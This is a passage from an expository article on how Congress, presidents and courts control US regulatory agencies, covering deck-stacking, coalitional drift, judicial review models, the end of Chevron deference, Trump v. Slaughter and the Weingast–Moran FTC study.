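| Warranty on cars' pollution controls | 18 months or 18,000 miles, longer only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed | 5 years or 50,000 miles | 2 years or 24,000 miles |

Demanding procedures tend to favour established companies, which hold much of the relevant information and can afford lawyers. Prospective owners of new plants are less likely to speak up. Industry witnesses strongly supported most of the House's procedural changes.

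The warranty proposal was more indirect. Car makers were expected to honour a long warranty only if their own dealers did the maintenance, which would take business from some 400,000 independent repair shops. The Federal Trade Commission had already warned that this could harm competition, so by giving it a veto over longer warranties, the House would in effect have chosen the short one.

Congress also set up a commission to study air quality, and opponents of the clean-air rules tried to use it to delay them. Senator Frank Moss of Utah, a state with many national parks, proposed that Congress pass nothing on the subject until the study was complete. The Senate rejected his proposal by 63 votes to 31.

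This history is good evidence that legislators treated procedures as part of the policy, but weaker evidence that procedures controlled the EPA. McCubbins and colleagues did not trace the agency's later decisions, and most attempts at deck-stacking failed when the other chamber saw what effect they would have. McCubbins and colleagues also inferred each chamber's goals partly from the bills those goals are meant to explain. Asimow points out that Congress generally justifies extra steps as a way to get better-considered rules and does not mention protecting favoured interests.

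### Drift by agencies and drift by successors

In a comment published alongside the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle objected that a coalition's policies are at risk from its successors in office as well as from the agency. Measures against bureaucratic drift can make coalitional drift worse, because an agency that obeys the current legislators will also obey those who replace them.

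Suppose the coalition wants a soot limit of 0.4, and an agency left alone would set 0.5. If the coalition's annual loss is the square of the gap between the actual limit and the one it wants, it loses 0.01 a year under this agency. If a congressional committee tightly controls the agency, the limit will be 0.4 while the coalition runs the committee. But if successors who want 0.7 take over, the agency will set 0.7, and the coalition will lose 0.09 a year. Tight control is therefore better for the coalition only in years when the chance that its opponents are in charge is below one in nine, and few coalitions could count on that for the whole life of a law.

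A coalition can guard against its successors by giving officials long fixed terms, limiting the number of political appointees and making the agency hard to investigate. But then nobody can correct the agency when it sets a policy the coalition didn't want.

Asimow, drawing on work by Jeffrey Hill and James Brazier, doubts that deck-stacking through ordinary notice and comment avoids this dilemma. Deck-stacking ties the agency to outside groups, which do not leave office after an election, but notice and comment gives opponents of the original law the same right to take part as supporters. The best-organized groups when the agency proposes a rule may be the ones that lost when Congress passed the law. Fire alarms alert current legislators, so they protect the enacting coalition only while people like its members still hold power.

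Writing jointly as McNollgast, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast later applied the idea of coalitional drift to the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that created notice and comment. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast 1999) calls it political drift and includes cases in which officials already in power, such as a president or committee chair, use their influence over an agency to escape a bargain they had joined. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have placed heavy procedural limits on the agencies of the New Deal, his expansion of federal regulation. Six years later his party helped pass the Administrative Procedure Act with little opposition.

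McNollgast attribute the change to Democrats' expectation, after Roosevelt died in 1945, that a Republican would probably become president. Procedures that slowed policy changes would now protect New Deal rules. Democrats had also held the presidency for 13 years, long enough to change the character of the courts that would enforce those procedures.

The timing fits this account well, but it also fits the traditional one, in which the act mostly codified practices that courts and agencies had already developed. McNollgast analysed how members voted on the 1940 bill but could not do the same for the 1946 act, because Congress passed it without recording individual votes. Asimow found no sign in the act's legislative history that politicians wanted to make oversight easier, although they might not have announced such a motive.

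### Control at the expense of accuracy

Procedures that make an agency more predictable can also make it less expert. Bawn's *Political Control versus Expertise* (1995) models this tradeoff, according to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes. In the model, a coalition that reduces procedural uncertainty (doubt about what the agency will do) has to accept more technical uncertainty (doubt about whether a regulation is the best one), and vice versa.

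In the soot example, suppose that tying the agency to evidence from the coalition's supporters halves its bias but leaves it knowing only whether the harm is above or below one half. The lost information makes the legislature worse off by 0.021, so the procedure helps only when the original bias is above one-sixth. If the harm could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, and the agency again learned only which half it was in, the threshold would rise to one-third. Legislators should therefore give an agency more freedom when the subject is more uncertain, even if they do not fully trust the agency.

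A procedure's effect on accuracy also depends on whom it brings in. In 1999 Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo modelled administrative procedures with interest groups that hold their own information. A simple case shows why a coalition may want to hear from its opponents. Suppose the harm from soot is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. An industry group and a health group each have a 50% chance of holding a study that proves which it is. A group that has a study can publish or hide it, but neither group can forge one.

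If nobody takes part, the agency's best limit is 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.09. If only the industry group takes part, it will publish a study that shows low harm and hide one that shows high harm. The agency will know this, so it will treat silence as a sign of high harm and set the limit at 0.6, and the expected loss falls to 0.06. If both groups take part, one will publish whenever it has favourable evidence, and the expected loss falls to 0.045. A coalition that shuts out its opponents therefore loses some of the information they would have provided.

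### Tests of deck-stacking

Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, provided one of the clearest tests of the deck-stacking theory. Congress changed how the programme paid physicians, to raise fees for general care relative to surgery and other procedures. The agency that ran Medicare then worked out the details through notice and comment. If the theory is right, the agency should have listened most to the physicians whom Congress meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla 1998) found that the agency was instead more responsive to physicians who expected their fees to fall.

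People facing a loss have a strong reason to comment, which may explain the result. As Balla acknowledges, the result does not mean that Congress had little influence, because members can influence an agency in other ways. Notice and comment is open to everyone, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that this procedure by itself favours the winners of a legislative fight, but weaker evidence against the same claim about more targeted measures, such as a burden of proof. The evidence also comes from a single reform by a single agency.

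State governments allow wider comparisons. Surveys of state administrators, which Neal Woods has used to study rulemaking, can cover many agencies with different procedures, but they record which outsiders officials believe are influential, not which rules changed. States have also passed their own administrative procedure acts, and *The political economy of state-level administrative procedure acts* (de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh 2004) examines the politics behind them. McNollgast's account of the 1946 federal act implies that a party should be most eager to pass such a law when it holds power but expects to lose it. Fifty states provide many more chances to check this than one act of Congress does. But even a perfect match would show only that politicians expected procedures to protect their policies. Testing whether the procedures did so would require evidence of what agencies later decided.

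Agencies also use their control of the rulemaking process to insulate themselves from political interference, according to research that the political scientist Rachel Potter describes in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*. For example, an agency that chooses when to publish a proposal can influence who will be paying attention.

### Structure as a compromise with opponents

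Moe, whose survey had helped bring agency theory into political science, thought McCubbins and colleagues had overestimated the winning coalition. His 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, opens with the sentence "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*).

Moe argued that interest groups shape agency structure under two main pressures. The first is political uncertainty. The group that wins a new agency knows that its enemies may one day hold power, so it asks for detailed rules, professional staff and few political appointees, even where these make the agency slow or rigid. It would not choose this design if it were sure of staying in control. The second is political compromise. The losing group usually has enough votes to demand concessions that weaken the agency, such as rights of appeal, opportunities for delay and requirements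 to justify decisions with objective studies. Presidents, who want agencies they can direct, then add arrangements of their own.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to make workplaces safer, shows both pressures. Labour unions feared unfriendly administrations and obtained mechanisms to force the agency to act. Business could not stop the law but got authority under it divided. OSHA writes and enforces the rules from within the Labor Department, a separate institute does research, and an independent commission hears employers' appeals. Almost forty years later, *What We Learn in Troubled Times* (Bisom-Rapp, 2009) still described the administration of the law as "fractured".

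Moe also examined the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which dates from 1972. Its original law required it to invite outsiders to develop safety standards instead of simply writing its own. Moe saw the commission's structure as the result of a political fight. He called it "a means of political attack and defense" that had little to do with protecting consumers. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had seen it as an instrument of control. Asimow notes that in 1987 they used the commission and OSHA as examples of how legislators let outsiders control an agency's agenda.

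The disagreement is partly about who counts as the principal. The 1989 article by McCubbins and colleagues in effect answers one part of Moe's case by treating the coalition as a group of politicians who disagree and use procedures to stop one another from cheating. McNollgast went further and accepted Moe's point that organized groups foresee later policy changes and demand protection against them. The remaining dispute is whether procedures serve only the winners or also reward the losers. Asimow sides with Moe on many of the more elaborate procedures and calls them "bones thrown to losers".

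The procedures alone seldom show which theory explains them, because both theories predict delay. One holds that delay warns the winners that the agency is departing from their bargain, and the other that it helps the losers obstruct the agency. Knowing who asked for the delay helps, but even that can be ambiguous. The steel companies and builders that supported the House's procedures in 1977 could be seen either as constituents the House was favouring or as opponents of regulation who wanted to weaken the EPA.

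Moe also held that the choices made when an agency is created usually matter more than later ones. This claim is hard to reconcile with the finding, which Gersen (2011) reports in *Designing Agencies*, that governments often restructure or abolish agencies. Congress also does not always make those initial choices. Howell and Lewis (2002) observe that presidents who cannot persuade Congress to create an agency often create one themselves. President Nixon created the EPA through a reorganization plan.

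### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Independent commissions were the main American example of an agency structure that protected policy from later presidents. Congress gave them broad powers on the understanding that a president could dismiss their members only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

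As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The FTC uses such power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, so the president must be able to remove those who run it. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now probably invalid. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. The dissenters asked why only monetary policy should get an exception. The Court did not decide how far presidents may remove lower-ranking officials.

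The ruling changes bargains that Congress made long ago. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given commissions so much power if they had not been independent. In the soot example, Congress loses 0.083 if it sets the limit itself and 0.040 if it delegates to an independent commission with a bias of 0.2. If the commission now follows a president whose preferred limit is always 0.3 away from Congress's, the loss is 0.090, so Congress would rather have kept the decision, but the commission already has the power.

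To take back regulatory power, Congress must pass a new law, which Gorsuch expected a president to veto. Overriding the veto would require two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 of the 100 senators could block it. McCubbins and colleagues had described this problem in 1989, arguing that a court can upset a bargain as easily as an agency can, and that the politicians who made the bargain may be unable to restore it. They also expected procedures to be least effective against the Supreme Court, which answers to no higher court.

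Congress keeps many of its other tools. It can still divide or abolish agencies by passing laws, and the Senate can still refuse to confirm nominees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. A statute could also forbid a commission to act without a quorum, which would let the Senate stop the commission's work by leaving seats empty.

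Congress could also require more than a simple majority for each decision. Many commissions give the president's party a bare majority of seats, such as three out of five, so requiring four votes would give the other party a say. A president could get around a rule that required four-fifths of the members in office by dismissing the two opponents and letting the remaining three decide. If the rule always required four votes, those dismissals would leave the commission unable to act.

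Quorums and voting rules can stop a commission from adopting a policy that Congress dislikes, but they don't help if the president wants the commission to do nothing. To counter inaction, Congress needs duties and deadlines that someone can ask a court to enforce.

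## Courts as monitors of agencies

Judicial review works like fire-alarm oversight, except that a judge answers the complaint instead of a legislator. The people a rule affects bring the lawsuits and pay for them, and they often have good reason to sue. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) notes that agencies issue about 75 major rules a year, many with annual effects of $100 million or more. A lawsuit that costs an industry $1 million and could save it $100 million is worth bringing even with a 2 per cent chance of success. An internal EPA review found that 80 per cent of its rules had led to litigation. Other researchers found a lower rate, but they may have counted more trivial rules.

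Judges can also make an agency explain its decisions. Under hard look review, they treat a rule as arbitrary unless the agency connects its data to its choice. Because federal judges serve for life, they can keep enforcing a law long after the coalition that passed it has left office.

### Bargaining over the scope of review

Congress can decide how much courts review agency decisions. A statute can name the court, limit who may sue and when, or rule out review altogether. It can also set how much evidence an agency needs to support its findings. Under the law that created OSHA, the agency's findings bind courts only if "substantial evidence" supports them. Stephenson (2006) notes in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* that some judges consider this stricter than the ordinary test.

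The political scientist Charles Shipan argued in *Designing Judicial Review* (1997) that legislators and interest groups fight over judicial review provisions because they expect these provisions to affect policy. A group will ask for broad review if it expects judges to be friendlier than the agency, and for narrow review or none if it trusts the agency more. Shipan's main case was the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission.

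The soot example shows how court review can divide a coalition. The existing limit is 0.1. The House wants 0.7, the Senate 0.5 and the president 0.3, and they have agreed on 0.4. An agency left alone would set 0.5. Suppose the judges prefer 0.25 and uphold any new limit they like at least as much as the old one. They will accept anything up to 0.4, so the agency will set 0.4. The president gains from review, but both chambers would rather have the agency's 0.5. If the bill tells judges to defer to the agency, and they then accept limits up to 0.45, the agency will set 0.45.

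Judges who shared the coalition's aim of 0.4 would not restrain the agency here. They would accept anything up to 0.7, so the agency would set 0.5.

### When the court sees only part of the work

A judge can see that an agency held hearings and answered comments, but not how carefully its economists checked their estimates. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models an overseer in this position. The agency decides whether to propose a rule and how much visible and hidden work to put into it. The overseer sees the visible work, infers the rest, and either approves the rule or keeps the old policy. Both want a better rule, but only the agency has to do the work, and the overseer values the old policy more than the agency does.

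Suppose the quality of a rule is 0.8 times the sum of the square roots of the visible and hidden days spent on it, so each added day of either kind helps less than the one before. The cost to the agency is the square of the total number of days, counted in hundreds, because each extra day takes staff from increasingly important work. Without review, the agency does best with 100 days of each kind, which gives a quality of 16, a cost of 4 and a net value of 12. The agency values the old policy at 10, so it goes ahead with the rule.

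A court that values the old policy at 17 would reject that rule. The agency must therefore do more visible work, but this makes every further day more costly, so it cuts back on the hidden work:

| | Visible days | Hidden days | Quality | Cost | Left for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 100 | 16 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Court requires 17 | 162 | 73 | 17 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Court requires 18 | 245 | 47 | 18 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

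The court that requires 17 gets a better rule, but an inefficient one, because the same 235 days, split evenly, would have produced a quality of 17.3.

The court that requires a quality of 18 gets no new rule, because the agency prefers to keep the old policy, which is worth 10 to it. Both would gain if the agency put in 130 days of visible work and 130 of hidden work, since quality would be 18.2 and the agency would be left with 11.5. But the court cannot see the hidden work and has to estimate it. If it saw 130 visible days, it would correctly expect only about 86 hidden ones, for a quality of 16.5, and would reject the rule.

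An agency in this model has no reason to hide its work. If the court that requires 17 could see all of that work, the agency could satisfy it at a cost of 5.1 instead of 5.5. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore favor making effort easier to demonstrate, or making overseers more expert, over forcing agencies to disclose more.

Whether judicial review benefits the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. If its goals are sound but its staff are reluctant to work, a demanding court helps, unless it demands so much that the agency gives up. If the staff work hard but want the wrong policy, and their time has other good uses, review helps only when it stops the rule. Suppose the public, like the court, values the old policy at 17. A rule of quality 17 that took 5.5 worth of effort then leaves the public worse off, because the rule only makes up for the loss of the old policy and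 the effort could have been used elsewhere.

### Long records as signals

Critics of hard look review doubt that judges understand the material they review. The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote, "Courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand." In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's ban on asbestos products and asked for more analysis of matters such as substitute products and the discounting of future benefits. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity thought the judges lacked the expertise to make such demands and were almost certainly wrong.

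Stephenson accepted the critics' premise for the sake of argument and showed that a record judges cannot follow may still inform them, because it is expensive to produce. Suppose OSHA is considering a limit on a chemical that would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. OSHA knows the true number and thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves at least 6. The court will uphold the rule only if it expects at least 12. From that range alone, the court would expect 10 and oppose the rule. But OSHA would not have issued the rule for fewer than 6, so the court can raise its estimate to 13, the middle of the range from 6 to 20, and uphold it.

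Now suppose OSHA requires a rule to save at least 12 lives and the court requires at least 18. OSHA's decision to regulate raises the court's estimate only to 16. If OSHA also compiles a record, a burden it weighs as heavily as the loss of four lives, the court can infer that the rule saves at least 16. Its estimate then rises to 18, just enough to uphold the rule. The court will still uphold rules that save between 16 and 18 lives, which it would have rejected with full knowledge.

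An agency more eager to regulate would not get more rules past this court. If OSHA were satisfied with 10 lives, the court would need a record costing as much as OSHA would spend to save 6 lives. OSHA would again propose only rules that save 16 or more, but it would spend more on the record for each. Critics complain that hard look review slows rulemaking, which they call ossification. In Stephenson's model, review works by deterring low-value rules.

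A thick record can signal a rule's merits to a court only if the agency and the court share some goals. The record is weaker evidence that a rule saves lives if the agency values the rule partly because it protects established companies from competitors, and it is no evidence if the agency cares only about that protection.

### How often agencies lose

In both models, an agency that knows what the court wants never loses, since it doesn't propose rules that the court would reject. Courts can therefore have a strong influence on agencies even when agencies rarely lose.

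In practice, agencies often lose in court. Stiglitz trained language models on experts' annotations to classify the outcomes of about 500,000 published federal decisions. Between 1920 and 2020, agencies won about 58 per cent of disputes over the meaning of statutes in the courts of appeals and 50 per cent in the Supreme Court.

For forty years, courts decided such disputes under the rule in *Chevron* (1984). A judge first asked whether the statute was unclear on the point at issue and, if it was, had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another seemed better (Congressional Research Service 2024). Stiglitz found that this instruction had little effect on how often agencies won in the courts of appeals. Nearly all the estimates statistically ruled out a change as large as five percentage points.

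One possible reason is that agencies took more risks. In a simple version of Stiglitz's model, judges' tolerance for bold readings is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agency gains more from a bolder reading if it survives. The agency chooses a reading with a boldness of 0.5 and wins half the time. If every judge becomes 0.2 more tolerant, the agency could keep the same reading and win 70 per cent of cases, but it gains more by raising the boldness to 0.6 and winning 60 per cent. Its win rate therefore rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

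Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) supports the opposite conclusion. The courts of appeals upheld 71 per cent of the 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes it covers, from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won almost 25 percentage points more often when judges applied *Chevron* than when they did not. But judges had some choice about whether to apply it, and a judge who disliked an interpretation could call the statute clear and avoid deferring. Stiglitz avoids this problem by comparing periods, though many judges and statutes also changed in the 1980s.

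Judges' politics also affect whether courts accept agencies' interpretations of statutes. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018), in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, found that the most conservative panels accepted liberal interpretations 18 per cent of the time when they did not apply *Chevron* deference and 66 per cent when they did. The most liberal panels accepted conservative interpretations 18 per cent of the time without *Chevron* and 51 per cent with it. Deference narrowed the gap between liberal and conservative panels in accepting liberal interpretations from 63 percentage points to 25.

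None of these studies measures what the Congress that passed each law wanted. A court that overturns an agency's decision may be restoring the original bargain or replacing it with the judges' own preference, and win rates can't distinguish between the two.

### The end of *Chevron* deference

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. If a statute gives the agency discretion, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and acted reasonably. Earlier rulings based on *Chevron* still stand.

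The ruling could in principle help enacting coalitions, though the benefit may be small. Under *Chevron*, a new president's appointees could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another, whereas a court's reading is harder to change. But Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack studied two decades of cases in which the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld an agency's reading under *Chevron*, and found that agencies rarely reversed those readings later, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*.

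Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, counted 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling:

| How the court resolved the dispute | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear term | 49 | 27 | 55% |
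| All | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Goodwin and Holm, who work for an advocacy group that favours regulation, compare the 57 per cent win rate with rates above 70 per cent under *Chevron*. They advise agencies to argue that their statutes give them discretion. The 89 per cent figure may overstate the value of that argument, because a judge who already agrees with the agency can rule for it on that ground. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), accepts that the win rate fell and welcomes the fall as what *Loper Bright* was meant to achieve. Government lawyers see less change. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent".

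Early figures probably exaggerate the lasting effect on agencies' win rates, because agencies wrote many of the disputed rules when they still expected deference. In the example above, an agency that had chosen a reading of 0.6 would win only 40 per cent of cases once deference ended. After it returned to 0.5, it would win half. The lasting effect would then mainly be more cautious rules, which can't be measured by counting court cases.

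Some rulings clearly depended on the change. A trial court used *Chevron* to uphold a Labor Department rule on tipped workers' pay, but an appeals court struck the rule down under *Loper Bright* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, *Loper Bright in Action*, 2025). Another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to reject the National Labor Relations Board's long-standing practice of making national policy through individual cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026).

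### Judges as another principal

A court acts as another principal with its own preferences because it makes the decision itself, whereas a monitor that only reported on the agency would leave the decision to Congress. Rodriguez similarly described regulation as a process in which institutions compete for influence and control.

In the soot example, review brought the agency back to the agreed limit of 0.4 only because the judges happened to favour 0.25. If later judges favour 0.15, they will accept nothing above 0.2, so the agency will set 0.2. That is further from the bargain than the 0.5 it would have chosen without review. If they favour 0.35, they will accept 0.5 and review will change nothing. Only judges who favour a limit between 0.2 and 0.3 bring policy closer to the bargain. A coalition that relies on courts therefore depends on who the judges are decades later, and life tenure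 makes it hard to replace judges whose preferences do not protect the bargain.

The labour board's record suggests that this risk is real. Bloomberg Law examined 187 contested appeals decided since March 2021. The board won 81 per cent of those heard by panels with a majority of Democratic appointees, and 70 per cent of those heard by panels with a Republican-appointed majority. Either side can take a case to the appeals court in Washington, and loose rules on where to file have let employers bring many cases in the conservative Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Complainants can thus influence which judges hear their cases, as well as which disputes reach the courts.

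Courts are better at stopping agencies than at making them act. Stephenson notes that judges defer heavily to an agency that declines to start work on a rule. Judicial review therefore helps a coalition that fears overregulation more than one that fears inaction, unless the latter has written a specific duty to act into the law.

Judges' own preferences do less to weaken the other part of the monitoring argument, which is that courts make agencies give reasons for their decisions. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to put its evidence on the public record, where legislators and interest groups can use it however the court rules.

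## The Federal Trade Commission study and the problem of telling control from autonomy

An agency that can predict what a congressional committee will punish should seldom face a hostile hearing, just as one that can predict what judges will accept should seldom lose in court. Barry Weingast, a co-author of the deck-stacking theory, and Mark Moran, then a graduate student in economics, used this reasoning to defend congressional dominance theory. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), they tested the theory on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which by 1979 had a reputation as a runaway agency.

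### How a quiet committee could be in control

The theory assumes that members of Congress want to win re-election. Members join the committees that matter most to their voters, and each committee has a near-monopoly over its field. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, this makes the views of a subcommittee, and especially of its chair, more important than those of the full chamber.

Weingast and Moran described the committees' methods in a shorter article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982). Appropriations subcommittees give more money to agencies that serve members' constituents. Oversight committees influence the choice of agency heads well before the confirmation hearing. Their staff keep in informal contact with the agency, and members save hearings and investigations for agencies that get out of hand. Committees have to use this threat, which Weingast and Moran called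 the "club behind the door", less often when agencies fear it more.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson and others held the opposite view, that regulatory agencies had substantial autonomy. They usually cited as evidence that hearings were rare, confirmations were hasty and members of Congress knew little about agencies' work. Weingast and Moran replied that a committee in full control would produce the same evidence.

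A former student of Weingast's, writing for AIER, a free-market research institute, compares the committees' threat to nuclear weapons. The comparison is weak because critics of the theory doubt that committees can carry out their threats, and no one has that doubt about nuclear weapons.

### The FTC's rise and fall

In 1969 a committee of the American Bar Association said there would be no point in keeping the FTC unless it changed. President Nixon then appointed two chairmen who demanded change, Caspar Weinberger and Miles Kirkpatrick, as *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* recounts. Three consumer activists on the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC held hearings on subjects the agency later investigated. A 1975 law confirmed the FTC's power to write rules for whole industries, and the agency began sixteen major rulemakings within fifteen months, according to *Rules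 Without Reason* by Timothy Muris, a law professor who later chaired the FTC.

Michael Pertschuk became chairman in 1977. He had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. Under him, the FTC considered banning or restricting television advertising aimed at young children. *The Washington Post* warned that this would turn the agency into "a great national nanny".

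In autumn 1979 the Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings at which companies under investigation aired their grievances. The next spring, Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which gave the agency two days to close down, and then restored the money. The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 restricted the agency's use of companies' financial data, among other things. According to Weingast and Moran, the FTC closed nearly all its controversial rulemakings and antitrust suits over the following year and a half.

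Many in Congress said they had finally caught a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what its Senate overseers wanted until the overseers changed. The history supports at least the claim that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted. The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn, a severe critic of Pertschuk, reported in *The Wages of Zealotry* (1980) that earlier chairmen had begun all but three of the FTC's twenty or so rulemakings. As late as 1977, members of Congress were complaining that the agency moved too slowly.

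### Voting scores and cases

Weingast and Moran measured senators' preferences by the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100. The scores alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Weingast and Moran reported these changes:

| | ADA score in 1977 | ADA score in 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
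| Subcommittee average | 57 | 26 | −31 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 | −18 |
| Full Senate average | 46 | 38 | −8 |

After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's fourteen members remained, both among the least senior, and the Senate reduced the subcommittee to six members. Average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7.

Weingast and Moran also compared the subcommittee's scores with the mix of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. If the subcommittee was in control, a more liberal membership should have led to more cases under new consumer laws such as the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. It should also have led to fewer cases under older laws, such as the labelling rules for fur, wool and textiles, and the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small shops from the discounts that suppliers give large chains. The data fitted all these predictions.

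The statistical model relates the subcommittee's score to the odds that a case falls under a particular law. Suppose, for example, that each extra point raises the odds of a lending case by 3 per cent, and that 40 per cent of cases concern lending. A 31-point fall in the score would then cut that share to 21 per cent. Weingast and Moran predicted a drastic reduction of this kind after 1977.

They concluded that agencies reflect the wishes of their committees well, but that the committees may not represent Congress. On the ADA scale, an FTC that perfectly followed the subcommittee would have been 11 points more liberal than the Senate in 1977 and 12 points more conservative in 1979.

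### Weaknesses in the statistics

The comparison of scores and cases ends in 1976, just before the turnover that would have tested the theory best. It also covers only thirteen years. The FTC brought many cases each year, but the subcommittee had only one average score per year, so two unrelated trends could easily have produced the result.

Another problem is that the growth in lending cases is partly due to a law and a budget that the whole Congress approved. Congress did not pass the Truth in Lending Act until 1968, and it set aside money specifically to enforce it in 1969 and 1970 (Clarkson and Muris, *Constraining the Federal Trade Commission*, 1980). According to Wikisum, the original analysis had serious problems, and Weingast and Moran later redid it with the political scientist Randall Calvert.

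The dates of the score changes also fit the argument poorly. The new members arrived at the start of 1977, but the 31-point fall came between 1977 and 1979. Wendell Ford chaired the subcommittee in both years, so the fall in the chairman's score reflects a change in his own rating, not a new chairman. A six-member average is unstable too. If a senator who scores 10 replaces one who scores 90, the average falls by 13 points in a group of six but by only 6 in a group of fourteen.

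The 82 per cent figure depends on how divided the Senate was. If the average vote on the FTC split 65 to 35, someone who guessed that every senator voted with the majority would be right 65 per cent of the time without knowing any senator's score.

Two readers raised other objections in letters to *Regulation*, the magazine that had published the 1982 article. Paul Chassy, a law teacher, wrote that Ford had a good record on consumer protection despite a low ADA score. Chassy attributed the drop in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of an earlier FTC chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, and the drop in consumer cases to the FTC's decision to write general rules instead. Congress was, if anything, pressing for more consumer cases. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution objected that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House. He added that the subcommittee's turnover coincided with more skilful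 business lobbying and growing public doubts about regulation.

Weingast and Moran replied that energetic officials were part of the system, because they developed policies and Congress stopped those its constituents disliked. They compared the FTC to a firm designing a factory. The firm has to allow for union rules and unreliable suppliers, but profit still guides the design. They argued that internal factors, such as lawyers' wish for trial experience, could not explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year. But Chassy had attributed such changes to an internal factor, the change of chairman.

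### Whether Congress had the means

Moe criticized the theory most fully in a 1987 article, *Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*. He accepted that committees might control agencies, but said that Weingast and his colleagues had assumed that control existed and then shown how it could work. In his account, Nixon's chairmen dismissed the FTC's patronage appointees and turned it into an activist agency, while many members of Congress resisted losing the jobs. A study that leaves out the president will credit Congress with changes the president made.

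According to Wikisum, Moe also doubted each of the tools that committees supposedly use to control agencies. The president, not Congress, chooses agency heads, and the Senate usually accepts the choice. New legislation is hard to pass. A budget cut needs the agreement of other committees and the full chamber, and if the agency is enforcing a law too little, a cut makes the problem worse.

Clarkson and Muris had found similar weaknesses when they examined the FTC's own records. Its appropriation grew from $21 million in 1970 to almost $68 million in 1980, despite frequent opposition to its policies. Even in 1980, Congress cut the budget request by only 1.8 per cent. The FTC had hundreds of activities and could move money between them, so changing its total budget was a crude way to influence any one of them. In 1975 a committee sent it 96 questions, and the answers filled two file drawers,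 but Clarkson and Muris could find no policy that changed as a result.

They thought Congress could constrain the FTC only when the political climate turned generally hostile. Muris returned to the dispute in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), a comment on the 1983 article, and Weingast and Moran answered in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986).

The budget figures do not show whether Congress controlled the FTC. Weingast and Moran would expect Congress to give more money to an agency that did what its committees wanted, so the budget growth until 1977 could have been a reward. The questionnaire might have changed nothing because the FTC was already obedient. The small budget cut in 1980 is harder for the theory to explain, although Congress punished the FTC in other ways that year.

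Pertschuk provides some of the best evidence of how the threat worked, because he experienced it from both sides. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), a lecture he gave while still a commissioner, he recalled "heady power surges" as a Senate aide, when he had made FTC commissioners bend to the liberal majority on the oversight committees. He admitted that, as chairman, he did not fully grasp that death, retirement and elections had removed that majority. He also said that the FTC had dropped some proceedings when Congress threatened to act, before any law required it to. Pertschuk had reasons to blame Congress for the FTC's retreat, but his admission that he misjudged Congress did not flatter him.

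### Observational equivalence

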